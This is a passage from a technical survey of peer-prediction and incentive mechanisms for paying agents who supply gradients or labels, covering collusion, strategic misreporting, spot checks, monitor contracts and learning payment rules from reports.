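The distance rule makes eight data points the best choice for agents that send the averages they computed. Agents that can send anything can do better by all agreeing on an invented answer, and a single agent can gain by misreporting even when the other nine are honest.

### The same invented answer from everyone

Under Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu's rule with ten agents, each agent receives 17.89 minus 64/σ² times the squared distance between its report and the mean of the others' reports. If all ten send the same made-up vector without using any data, every distance is zero and each agent receives 17.89, almost twice the average pay for honest work. If sending a vector still costs 1, each makes a profit of 16.89 per round, while the payer spends 178.89 instead of 90 and learns nothing about the gradient.

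No agent gains by breaking the agreement alone, because 17.89 is the highest possible payment and any other report lies some distance from the shared vector. An agent that went back to averaging eight points would make a profit of at most 0.89, and would make that much only if the shared vector equaled the true gradient. The agreement is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, and it is more tempting than the one in which nobody takes part because it pays agents far more than honest work does.

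Ten identical vectors would look suspicious, but the agents could disguise them. If each adds random noise as large as the sampling error of an eight-point average, the reports look like honest averages from a source with a different mean. Average pay is then 9, which leaves a profit of 8. The disguise requires every agent to add noise, even though any one of them could raise its own pay to 17 by leaving it out.

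The variants of the rule have the same weakness. Ten identical vectors earn 17 each with the correction for noise in the other reports, and 9 each in the circle with a fixed total. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that Cai and colleagues' more general rule is also vulnerable to collusion.

The same thing happens with labels. In the picture example, two agents that always report "cat" without looking receive 0.156 each, while two honest agents break even. Waggoner and Chen proved that peer prediction always has some uninformative equilibrium. If nobody else's report depends on the picture, looking at it doesn't help an agent predict those reports. Shnayder and colleagues recount that Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that with two agents, two labels and a single task, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than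 honesty.

### False reports that pay while the others are honest

Now suppose that nine agents each average eight points honestly, and the tenth sends a fixed vector c without using any data. The mean of the nine has an expected squared error of σ²/72, so the tenth agent's expected payment is

17.89 − 64/72 − 64‖c − m‖²/σ² = 17 − 64‖c − m‖²/σ²

where m is the true gradient. For the zero vector, this is 17 − 64‖m‖²/σ². Training moves m towards zero, while noise in the data keeps σ² above zero. Late in training, the zero vector therefore earns almost 17, and an agent does better by sending it than by working.

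Let B = σ²/‖m‖². On average, the mean gradient of B data points is as close to the true gradient m as the zero vector is. If sending the zero vector costs 1, an agent in the ten-agent case does better by sending it than by working honestly whenever B is greater than 4. B is McCandlish and colleagues' simplest estimate of the critical batch size, which is often large. In Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu's linear regression, if the 100 weights have a total squared error of E, then ‖m‖² = 4E and σ² = 4(101E + 100). B is therefore always above 101, and an agent that sends zeros expects more than 16.37 from the first round.

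With these costs, the zero vector is more profitable than ν honest points whenever B is greater than ν/2. If a payer wants ten agents to supply one critical batch between them, it asks each for about B/10 points, so the zero vector is always more profitable than the requested work.

An agent that has computed an honest average can also gain by shrinking it, which means multiplying it by a number λ below 1. If the average uses s points, the expected squared distance becomes

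(1 − λ)²‖m‖² + λ²σ²/s + σ²/72

When λ falls slightly below 1, the second term shrinks immediately, while the first hardly grows. With eight points, the best factor is 8/(8 + B). The agent's expected squared error is then σ²/(8 + B), as if it had B extra data points for free. This also gives it less reason to collect its own. The best sample size falls to 8 − B points, or to none at all if B is 8 or more. The formulas give these average profits when the other nine agents are honest:

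| B | Eight points, honest | Eight points, shrunk | Zero vector | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | −48 | 1 (seven points, shrunk) |
| 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 4 (four points, shrunk) |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 (zero vector) |
| 101 | 0 | 7.41 | 15.37 | 15.37 (zero vector) |

An agent always gains by shrinking its average a little, so honest eight-point averages are not an equilibrium once agents can misreport. If the others multiply their averages by some factor, an agent's best response is to multiply its own by 8/(8 + B) times that factor, so the only factor that is a best response to itself is zero.

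On average, a shrunken report is closer to the true gradient than an honest one. Shrinking still harms the payer, because averaging ten reports partly cancels their sampling errors but not a shared pull towards zero. At B = 4, the average of ten honest reports has an expected squared error of σ²/80. The error is σ²/30 if all ten agents shrink their reports by a third. If they all send zeros, it is σ²/4 and training stops.

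An agent that does no work may have a less crude option than sending zeros. The payer publishes the updated model every round, so an agent that knows the step size can work out the previous round's average gradient, which is based on 80 data points. If the true gradient has barely changed, sending that average earns about 16.2.

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes a payment scheme for agents that might manipulate their gradients. Its main result is that training still converges accurately and is ε-incentive compatible, meaning roughly that no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. But a smaller ε requires higher payments from the agents, and some may then find it not worth taking part.

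### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

For yes-or-no labels, the payer can make agreement without work unprofitable by giving each agent several tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward only agreement beyond what the agents would have reached by chance.

In the simplest version, two agents label one picture in common, and each also labels another picture that the other doesn't see. The payer works out an agent's score in two steps:

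1. Add 1 if the two labels for the shared picture agree.
2. Subtract 1 if the agent's label for its other picture agrees with the peer's label for the peer's other picture.

The pictures in the second step are unrelated, so any agreement there comes from how often each agent uses each label.

Suppose that 80% of the pictures show cats and that an agent that looks is right 90% of the time. An honest agent reports "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Two honest agents agree on a shared picture 82% of the time and on unrelated pictures with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. The average score for honest work is therefore 0.205. Other strategies compare as follows:

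| What the two agents do | Agreement on the shared picture | Agreement by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Both always report "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both report "cat" at random, 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| One always reports "cat", the other is honest | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both look and swap the labels | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
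| One swaps the labels, the other is honest | 0.18 | 0.385 | −0.205 |

An agent that doesn't look has an average score of zero, whatever its peer does. If looking costs 0.1, multiplying the score by 0.49 pays honest agents exactly their cost, but agents that don't look also break even, like the guessers at 5/32. A steeper rule again fixes this. If the payer pays the full score and charges 0.105 for taking part, honest agents still receive 0.1 on average, but agents that don't look lose 0.105 on average. The budget therefore balances in expectation without rewarding agents who collude on a constant answer.

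Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any agent more. Agents may differ in accuracy, as long as each is right more than half the time when it works. The second result also requires that agents can't tell the tasks apart before doing them. Otherwise they could plan to say "cat" for some pictures and "tiger" for others, and their reports would match more often on shared pictures than on unrelated ones. Shnayder and colleagues prevent one form of this coordination by showing each agent the tasks in a different random order.

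Blind agreement is still an equilibrium, though it no longer pays. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove it by assuming a chance, however small, that an agent's peer is a trusted rater who always works and reports honestly. The payer doesn't have to know who the trusted raters are, but the rewards have to be large enough to make looking worthwhile when everyone else is blind. If 5% of peers are trusted and they are also right 90% of the time, looking raises an agent's average score by only 0.05 × 0.205, or about 0.01. The multiplier then has to be about 9.8, and honest agents receive 2 on average, twenty times their cost. A charge for taking part would reduce the payer's spending, but agents in a blind group would then rather leave than start working.

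### More than two labels

With more than two labels, agents may gain by merging similar ones. Suppose two graders each find 25% of essays poor, 25% weak and 50% good. For each pair of grades, the next table gives the probability that the first grader sees one and the second sees the other, minus the probability if their opinions were independent. Shnayder and colleagues call this table the *Delta matrix*.

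| | Poor | Weak | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.0775 | 0.0175 | −0.095 |
| Weak | 0.0175 | 0.0575 | −0.075 |
| Good | −0.095 | −0.075 | 0.17 |

If the payer counts only identical grades as agreement, two honest graders have an average score of 0.0775 + 0.0575 + 0.17 = 0.305. But when one grader reports "poor", the other is more likely than usual to report "weak". If both graders report "poor" whenever they see a weak essay, their average score also includes the two entries of 0.0175 and rises to 0.34. Honest grading is still an equilibrium, but the graders earn more if they both merge the two grades.

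Shnayder and colleagues solve this with *correlated agreement*, in which the payer counts two grades as agreeing if their entry in the Delta matrix is positive, so "poor" and "weak" now match. Honest graders' average score is then the sum of all the positive entries, here 0.34. No strategy can beat this, because each pair of grades adds either its whole entry or nothing to the average score. A grader who always sends the same grade averages zero, because every row and column of the matrix sums to zero.

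This makes the rule *informed truthful*, meaning that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty and every strategy that ignores the essay pays strictly less. Other strategies that depend on the essay may pay as much as honesty. In this example, "poor" and "weak" match the same grades, so graders lose nothing by merging them. On a five-point scale where each grade matches only itself and its neighbors, merging grades reduces the score. The payer needs to know only which entries are positive, and with enough tasks can estimate this from the reports.

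Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. A rule that counted only identical grades as agreement would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. Correlated agreement would have made merging grades strictly unprofitable for about half of all the questions. No rule in this family can do this for every pattern of opinion, because under some patterns at least one other strategy always pays as well as honesty.

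### Relabelled truth

In the picture example, agents that look at the picture and then swap "cat" and "tiger" in their reports earn as much as honest agents. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, show that a payer who doesn't know in advance how likely each answer is can't fully prevent this. For any payment rule such a payer can use and any way of relabelling the answers, there is a situation in which the relabelled truth pays at least as much as the truth.

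For example, the payer may not know whether 80% of the pictures show cats or 80% show tigers. Honest agents in a cat-heavy collection send the same pattern of reports as agents that swap the labels in a tiger-heavy one, so the payer must pay both groups the same. If honest agents earn strictly more than swapping agents in the cat-heavy collection, then swapping agents must earn strictly more than honest agents in the tiger-heavy one.

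Kong and Schoenebeck come close to this limit with their *Disagreement Mechanism*, in which agents report what they saw and predict what the others will report. The payer rewards each agent for agreement and the whole group for disagreement. Colluding agents each earn more by agreeing more, but this lowers the group's reward. Honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy, except those in which they all relabel their honest reports in the same way, which pay the same.

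Relabelling is probably not a serious threat, because all the agents have to agree on the same swap and still have to do the work. A few honest peers also make it less profitable. In the example, the average score of agents that swap labels falls from 0.205 to 0.164 if a tenth of peers always tell the truth.

### Cheap signals and occasional checks

Agents can get around these rules more easily if the tasks have some obvious feature. Suppose half the pictures have a bright background, regardless of the animal, and both agents report "cat" for bright pictures and "tiger" for dark ones. They always agree on shared pictures but only half the time on unrelated ones, so their average score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If cats and tigers are equally common, honest agents score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and they also have to make the effort to examine the animals.

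In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this problem is unavoidable if the payer doesn't know how the agents' observations are related. A student grading an essay, for instance, can see its length at a glance, and the payer, who sees only the reports, can't tell whether they reflect quality or length. For any rule that depends only on those reports, there are situations in which all the agents would earn more by reporting an easily observed signal than by doing the work. Shnayder and colleagues respond that correlated agreement still works if the best possible score from the easily observed signal is lower than the score for honest work, but that condition fails for the bright backgrounds.

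Gao and colleagues therefore compare some reports with trusted evaluations, such as grades from a teaching assistant. With probability p, the payer checks a report and rewards the agent for agreeing with the trusted evaluation. Otherwise, the agent receives a flat amount. Working is then a dominant strategy if

p × (expected reward for work when checked − expected reward for the best lazy report when checked) ≥ cost of the work

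In the example with bright backgrounds, suppose the trusted label is also right 90% of the time and the payer pays 1 for matching it. Looking again raises the chance of a match by 0.32, so p must be at least 0.1/0.32, or 31%.

Gao and colleagues show that also rewarding agreement between peers on the unchecked pictures never reduces the number of checks the payer needs, and may increase it. This holds under mild conditions for all the rules of this kind they knew of. In the example, suppose the payer gives 1 for matching a peer whenever it doesn't check. Honest agents expect 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72, whether or not the payer checks them. Agents that all report the background expect 0.5 when the payer checks and 1 when it doesn't, or 1 − 0.5p overall. The payer has to check 56% of the pictures instead of 31% to make honesty the better choice for the group. It has to check 73% to give a single agent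 a reason to start looking while the others still report the background, because that agent loses the reward for agreeing with its peers. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, since it lowers every score here by the same 0.5.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful. Gao and colleagues reach a different conclusion, partly because they count only the checks and treat rewards as free, which makes sense for grades or points. A payer that can offer 31.25 for matching a trusted label needs to check only 1% of the pictures. Without fines, each agent still receives 0.256 on average at either rate, the same as under the cheapest peer-comparison rule without fines.

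In the ten-agent case, the payer could draw its own eight-point average in one round out of ten and make the deviations in pay ten times as large. Collecting this data costs the payer an average of 0.90 per round, and a shared made-up vector no longer earns anything extra unless it is close to the true gradient. But the checks don't stop agents from shrinking their reports. Reporting the zero vector still earns 17 − 64/B on average, and would even if the payer compared reports with m itself. When pay depends on squared distance, an agent does best by reporting its best guess, which is not the honest average if the agent knows the gradient is short.

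### Making a monitor answerable for monitoring

A payer that can't check work may hire a monitor, but then has to make sure that the monitor really checks. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract for monitors whose observations are private and take effort to make.

The working paper, Rahman (2010), begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he will always report one. If she pays him a flat wage, he won't bother to count. Ann therefore sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which report will get him paid. Similarly, airport screening agencies add images of bombs to inspectors' screens, and some crowdsourcing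 jobs include images whose quality the payer already knows.

In the paper's main example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and effort costs each of them 1. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report this without looking. The owner therefore secretly asks Friday to work only, say, 90% of the time and to shirk otherwise. When Robinson's task is to monitor, he receives 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for reporting work if the owner asked for work, and 1/0.1 = 10 for reporting shirking if the owner asked for shirking. A wrong report earns nothing. If Robinson monitors, he always reports correctly and receives 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of his effort. He would also average 1 by reporting either answer without looking, so monitoring is a best response.

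The owner can make the shirking and the monitoring as rare as it likes, but the payments that depend on them grow without limit as they become rarer. Rahman adds that the owner could avoid losing any work by asking Friday to do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing the color of his socks. A more serious weakness is that Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but if they talk, neither has to make any effort.

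### One-way chains of monitoring

Agents can also monitor one another if at least one agent's incentive doesn't depend on the others. Gao and colleagues describe a peer-grading scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and each lower layer is checked against the one above it. With strong enough incentives at the top, honest grading is the only equilibrium.

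*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) works out the cheapest arrangement when agents have different but related tasks and the payer can't collect fines. Each task is a point on a line and has one of two answers, and nearby tasks are more likely to have the same answer. For two tasks at distance d, the probability of this is ½ + ½e^(−λd), where λ is the rate at which the answers change along the line. The payer knows the answer at point zero. An agent that works learns the answer to its own task, and one that shirks sends a report unrelated to it.

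Suppose there are two agents, the work costs each of them 0.1, and neighboring tasks have the same answer 82% of the time. The first agent's task is next to the payer's, and the second agent's task is one step farther away. Ichihashi and colleagues' formulas then give these totals:

| Arrangement | Average total payment | Can both agents shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's answer used to judge both agents | 0.600 | No |
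| Payer's answer used to judge the first agent, whose report is used to judge the second | 0.513 | No |
| As above, but the first agent also has to match the second | 0.466 | Yes |

In the one-way chain, the first agent receives slightly more than 0.3125 for matching the payer's answer, and the second receives the same amount for matching the first agent's answer. As with Halac and colleagues' two workers, the first agent does best by working whatever the second does, so the second can rely on the first to work. In a chain of any length, the average payment to an agent that costs c to motivate and is at distance d from its monitor is c(1 + e^(λd)), which grows quickly with distance.

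Mutual monitoring is cheaper because it uses more information. The first agent now receives 0.3125 only if its report matches both the payer's answer and the second agent's report. When both agents work, this happens 67% of the time instead of 82%, so the payer saves about 0.046 on average. But if the second agent shirks, working raises the first agent's chance of the bonus by only 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, less than the 0.1 cost of working. If the first agent shirks, the second agent's report matches the first's half the time whether or not the second agent works. Both agents shirking is therefore an equilibrium. The one-way chain prevents this but costs the payer about 10% more.

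The chain also gives the payer a reason to keep tasks close together, even when it would learn more by spreading them out. Ichihashi and colleagues show that the payer can largely avoid this conflict by assigning tasks at random and in secret. Agents usually get widely spaced tasks, but occasionally some get closely related ones, with a very large bonus for matching. An agent can't tell which kind of task it has, so it works every time. The average payment can then fall almost to 2c per agent, or 0.4 in total in the example. Like Rahman's contract, this depends on large payments in rare cases and on agents that don't share information with each other.

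## What the payer has to know in advance

To set up the distance rule, the payer needs to know the noise in a single data point, σ², and the agents' cost function. An error in either changes both the slope and the level of pay. The change in level usually does more harm, because an agent that expects to lose money won't take part.

### Errors in the noise or the cost

Suppose the payer puts σ̂² into the rule instead of the true σ², and assumes that each point costs k̂ when it really costs k. An agent that takes part then does best with

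s = ν × √[(σ²/σ̂²) × (k̂/k)]

If σ̂² is twice the true value, or if points cost twice what the payer assumed, the quantity under the root is one half. In either case the best size falls from 8 to about 5.7, or 6 in whole points.

Taking the square root roughly halves small percentage errors, and because points come in whole numbers, the smallest errors have no effect. If the payer has the costs right, eight points is still the best choice as long as σ̂² is no more than 11% too low or 14% too high.

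The level is much more sensitive. The average deduction for distance is 8.89, almost as large as the payment of 9. If σ̂² is 10% too low, the deduction grows by 11%, and each agent loses 0.99 per round for doing exactly what the payer asked. The formulas give these averages when all ten agents take part and choose their best size:

| Payer's error | Points used | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
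| None | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| σ̂² is 10% too high | 8 | 9.81 | 9 | 0.81 |
| σ̂² is 10% too low | 8 | 8.01 | 9 | −0.99 |
| σ̂² is double the true value | 6 | 11.96 | 7 | 4.96 |
| σ̂² is half the true value | 11 | 4.96 | 12 | −7.04 |
| Points cost twice the assumed amount | 6 | 6.04 | 13 | −6.96 |
| Points cost half the assumed amount | 11 | 11.42 | 6.50 | 4.92 |

If the payer assumes σ² is twice its true value, it spends about 120 on 60 points instead of 90 on 80 points. If it assumes half the true value, it gets nothing, because every agent would rather stay out. So a payer that knows σ² only to within 10% should add about 1 to each payment, or 11% of the cost of the work.

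Two errors can also cancel in their effect on the slope but leave the level wrong. If the payer assumes that σ² is twice its true value and that points cost 2 each, agents still use eight points, but each receives 25.89 for work that cost 9.

### Data that differ between agents

As calculated earlier, an agent whose data have a mean shifted by a quarter of σ keeps the right slope but loses 4 per round. If the agent takes part anyway, its report also moves the average the payer uses to judge each of the other nine agents. Each of them loses 0.05, which is enough to make them leave if the budget balances exactly.

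Agents' data will often differ slightly. Suppose each agent's mean has its own random shift, with an average squared length of σ²/16. The average payment for eight points then falls from 9 to 4.56. A payer that knows how much the sources vary can add the missing 4.44 to everyone's pay. An agent with no shift would then make a profit of 4 per round, while one whose squared shift is twice the average would lose 4 and would leave if it knew its data were unusual.

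### Estimating the noise from the other reports

Akbay and Tepedelenlioglu suggest that the payer estimate σ² from the other agents' reports, but they left the proof that the rule still works to a later journal version. Using an estimate requires a separate proof because the spread of those reports depends on how much work the other agents did, as well as on the noise in the data.

If the others each use s′ points, their reports have a variance of σ²/s′. A payer that believes each report contains ν points multiplies this variance by ν, so its estimate averages νσ²/s′. Treating the estimate as equal to its average, the expected payment becomes

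h(ν) + νh′(ν)(1 − s′/s)

Pay now depends only on how much an agent works relative to the others. Under the rule with a known σ², ten agents that used two points each would lose 20.67 apiece. Here they earn 6 each, because the payer mistakes their laziness for noisy data. But each could do better alone:

| Points used by each of the others | Profit from using the same number | Best reply | Profit from the best reply |
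|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 10.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 2.14 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 or 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Joint shirking therefore breaks down as agents raise their effort in response to one another. If they can adjust their effort finely, the best reply to s′ is √(8s′), and the only size that is a best reply to itself is eight. More generally, all agents can choose the same size s in equilibrium only if sh′(s) = νh′(ν). When marginal cost never falls, this holds only at s = ν. If agents can use only whole points, the increases can stop at seven, where each agent makes a profit of 1 and gains nothing by using an eighth point.

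The disadvantage to the payer of estimating σ² is that an agent's best choice is no longer always eight points but depends on what the others do, and the agents now share an interest in doing less. In repeated rounds, they might agree to use two points each and return to eight permanently if anyone breaks the agreement. An agent that breaks it earns 8 once instead of 6 in every round. If the agents can detect cheating, the agreement holds as long as they value the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. Detecting cheating would be difficult because they see only their own noisy payments and the updated model.

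The calculation so far ignores that the payer divides by the estimate. When an estimate varies, the average of its reciprocal exceeds the reciprocal of its average, so the deduction is too large on average. With ten agents, single-number reports and Gaussian noise, it is a third too large, and average pay for eight points falls from 9 to 6.04. The payer can correct this by multiplying the deduction by ¾. With Gaussian noise, the spread of the other reports is independent of their mean, so after this correction the formula above is exact and eight points each is an equilibrium. If reports have 100 entries with independent and equally large errors, the deduction is only 0.25% too large, and pay falls by 0.02 without any correction.

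When the payer knows σ², differences between the agents' data leave the slope right but make the average payment too low. A payer who estimates σ² mistakes these differences for noise and reduces the deduction accordingly, which restores the average payment to 9 but weakens the slope. With the random shifts described above, the agents then settle on six points each and make a profit of 2.

A payer with access to the data can avoid these problems by estimating σ² from a few points that it draws itself. If each gradient has 100 independent entries, an estimate from eight points is typically off by about 5%. The agents' choices can't affect this estimate, so each agent again does best by using eight points, whatever the others do.

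### Insuring a rule for labels

For labels, the payer has to know how likely two working agents are to agree. If both agents are right 90% of the time, the cheapest rule in the picture example pays 5/32 for a match and charges 5/32 for a mismatch. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* works out what happens under this rule if they are right only 80% of the time. They then match with probability 0.68, and honest work earns (0.68 − 0.32) × 5/32 = 9/160 on average, or about 0.056. This is less than the 0.1 cost of looking, so the agents leave.

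A rule that pays 1 for a match and charges 1 for a mismatch still works under the same error. At 80% accuracy, agents earn an average of 0.36 from honest work, or 0.26 after costs, and nothing from guessing. The rule works for any common accuracy above about 66%. But if the agents are 90% accurate, it pays each of them 0.64 on average, more than six times the cost. The paper describes the extra money as insurance.

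A payer that only needs protection down to 80% accuracy can pay less. If it pays 0.278 for a match and charges the same for a mismatch, agents at 80% accuracy break even, and agents at 90% receive 0.178 on average.

The circle of three labellers protects the payer in another way, because the payer doesn't need to know how often honest labels agree. With t = 2, working is at least as good as guessing whenever the labellers share an accuracy above 66%, and average pay stays at 0.1. The labellers bear the risk instead. At 90% accuracy, each owes 1.90 in 9% of rounds and receives 2.10 in another 9%. A labeller who is less accurate than the others also loses money on average.

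*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* adds a general *safety margin*, δ, to its linear program. Honest work must now earn at least c + δ, a false report at most c − δ, and a report without looking at most −δ. Among the tables that meet these conditions, the program picks the one whose largest reward or fine, κ, is smallest. Let η be the *total variation distance* between the true and assumed probabilities, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. An expected payment can then change by at most 2κη, so the original constraints still hold if η is at most δ/(2κ).

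For the picture example, the conditions give these payments:

| Error tolerated, η | Payment for a match | Payment for a mismatch | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| 0.12 | 8.13 | −15.63 | 3.85 |

Protection against small errors is cheap, but its cost grows without limit as η approaches 0.121. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% changes an agent's belief about its peer by 0.14, which is more than 0.121, so no margin guarantees protection against it. The rule that pays and charges 1 still works after this fall, but the margin has to cover every error of the same size, including a change in the mix of pictures that would let guessers earn money.

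*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* reports that Radanovic and Faltings proved in 2013 that no payment rule guarantees honesty for all probability distributions at once. For example, in the balanced collection, an agent that saw a cat expects its peer to report "cat" with probability 0.82. If 98.8% of the pictures show cats, an agent that saw a tiger has probably made a mistake, so it also expects its peer to report "cat" with probability 0.82. Because the two agents have the same belief about the peer, they expect the same payment for any given report under a rule that compares one pair of labels. Such a rule can't make "cat" strictly better for the first agent and "tiger" strictly better for the second.

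### Learning the probabilities while paying

A payer that gives out many tasks can start with expensive insurance and reduce that insurance as it learns. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* presents a two-phase method for doing this, the *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism* (DRAM).

1. In the warm start, the payer buys the true label for each task from an expert and rewards agents for matching it. This produces honest reports before the payer knows how the agents' labels are related. It works if agents are sufficiently more likely to report a label when it is right than when it is wrong.
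2. The payer then divides the remaining tasks into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, it uses all past reports to estimate how often each pair of labels occurs. It works out how wrong the estimate could be, adds just enough margin to cover that error, and keeps the resulting rule until the next period.

The margin has to be large enough in every period that the rule doesn't encourage lying, because lies would also corrupt the data for the next estimate.

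The paper measures success by *regret*, the total amount that agents receive beyond the cost of their work. With T tasks and N agents, regret grows in proportion to N√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Honest reporting remains the best choice throughout, with a probability that the payer can set as close to 1 as it likes. The square root arises because the error in an estimate from t tasks shrinks like 1/√t, and so does the extra payment per task. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore roughly doubles the total overpayment. The paper also proves that no method can do better in general, because two situations can be so alike that the payer needs many reports to tell them apart, even though the cheapest payment rule for one fails in the other.

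In a simulation, three agents with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% chose among three labels in a million tasks. In all 1,000 runs, honest work earned each agent at least 0.074 more per task than deviating would have. Every agent was programmed to be honest, and the gains from deviating were only calculated, so the simulation tests the incentives but doesn't show how real agents would behave.

The warm start took about 100,000 tasks in the simulation, although in theory its length grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of T. At 3.0 per true label, this costs about 300,000, a third of the 900,000 that the agents' work costs over all million tasks.

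DRAM also requires the payer to supply bounds on how often agents see each label and a limit on how much error the first robust rule can tolerate. In the simulation, the researchers calculated these inputs from the true probabilities. The proof assumes that agents care only about their pay for the current task. An agent that looks ahead might misreport now to raise its future pay.

### Costs that only the agents know

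So far the payer has known what the work costs, but workers often differ in ways the payer can't see. In the model of *Learning to Incentivize*, workers draw a new private cost for each task and make an effort only if it is below some cutoff. The smallest bonus for matching a random peer that gets everyone to work is

B = c_max / [(2P_H − 1)(P_H − P_L)]

where c_max is the highest possible cost, and P_H and P_L are again the chances of being right with and without effort.

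To see how much the choice of bonus matters, suppose that a careful look gives the right label 90% of the time, a free glance 60%, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The earlier formula for the cutoff then gives:

| Bonus for a match | Share of workers who look carefully | Average accuracy | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27% | 68% | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 57% | 77% | 0.45 |
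| 0.80 | 86% | 86% | 0.60 |
| 0.83 | 100% | 90% | 0.68 |

A payer that sets the bonus 16% too low, at 0.70 instead of 0.83, loses the effort of 43% of the workers. The loss is this large because each idle worker makes a match depend less on effort for everyone else. The distance rule, by contrast, dampens errors in the slope. The payer also has to give every worker the same bonus, so a worker whose cost of effort is close to zero keeps nearly all of it.

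*Learning to Incentivize* proposes asking the workers about their costs if the payer doesn't know the distribution. In each learning round, the workers report their costs and the payer draws a random cutoff. Workers who reported a cost below the cutoff can earn the bonus by matching a peer's answer. The others receive the bonus with a probability that doesn't depend on their answers. The payer sets each worker's bonus using only the costs that other workers reported.

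A worker might exaggerate its cost so that the payer raises everyone else's bonus, which would make its peers work harder and match it more often. But its reported cost might then land above the cutoff, and it would lose the chance to earn the bonus by working. A worker that understates its cost risks having to work for a bonus that doesn't cover that cost. In an approximate equilibrium, reported costs therefore stay close to the truth and get closer over time. The payer's total loss, compared with always offering the best bonus, grows no faster than about T^(2/3).

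*Sequential Peer Prediction* manages without cost reports. The payer tries out different bonuses and infers accuracy from how often answers match. If everyone is right with average probability p, two workers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

p = ½ + ½√(2 × match rate − 1)

A match rate of 0.82 implies an accuracy of 90%, and 0.68 implies 80%. If the labellers are honest and better than chance, a payer could use the match rate to notice that they are less accurate than it had assumed.

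Workers could try to raise future bonuses by slacking off whenever the bonus is low. To prevent this, the payer randomly divides them into two groups, compares workers only with peers in their own group, and sets each group's bonus using only the other group's answers, so nobody can influence their own future pay. Joint slacking isn't an equilibrium, because a worker whose cost is very low on some task gains by working. The rule also builds on Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, so blind agreement earns no bonus, a protection that *Learning to Incentivize* lacks.

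The payer learns more slowly when it asks workers for less information. The bound on its total loss over T rounds rises to about T^(3/4). Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound on the average loss per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 1,000 times when workers report their costs. Both methods assume that all workers' costs come from the same distribution, which doesn't change over time.

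### Federated learning with less prior knowledge

Two recent rules for federated learning drop some of these requirements. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* allows agents' data to differ and pays them to reduce the difference. An agent makes an effort by collecting examples that bring its mix of labels closer to a reference mix. Its remaining distance, δ, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. The payment rises with

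Q / (Φδ² + Φδ′² + Υ)

where δ′ is the distance of a randomly chosen peer. The payer chooses Q, while Φ and Υ come from a bound on how far apart the two agents' models can be in performance.

Under the distance rule, an agent with unusual data can only accept a loss or leave. Under this mechanism, it can earn more by collecting the examples it lacks. But the payer has to publish the reference mix, hold a validation dataset that follows it, and know the agents' common marginal cost of collecting data. It also needs values for Φ and Υ, which the paper puts at 300 to 30,000 and 200 to 20,000. If the payment is the natural logarithm of the expression above, only the ratio of the two constants affects how much effort agents make. That ratio is the same at both ends of the ranges, but moving both constants from one end to the other changes every payment by 4.6. The payer could therefore know how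 payments should vary with effort and still have little idea how large they should be.

The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if one agent's effort has only a limited effect on the other agents' payoffs. It doesn't show that pay equals cost at that equilibrium, and when collecting data costs too much, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. In experiments on four image datasets, models did worse when agents' data were more uneven. When one agent moved away from its calculated best effort and the others kept to theirs, that agent earned less on average over five rounds. The payoffs of four randomly selected agents stayed roughly constant during training. The paper presents this as a sign of equilibrium, but the evidence is weak because payoffs can be steady even when agents could earn more by acting differently.

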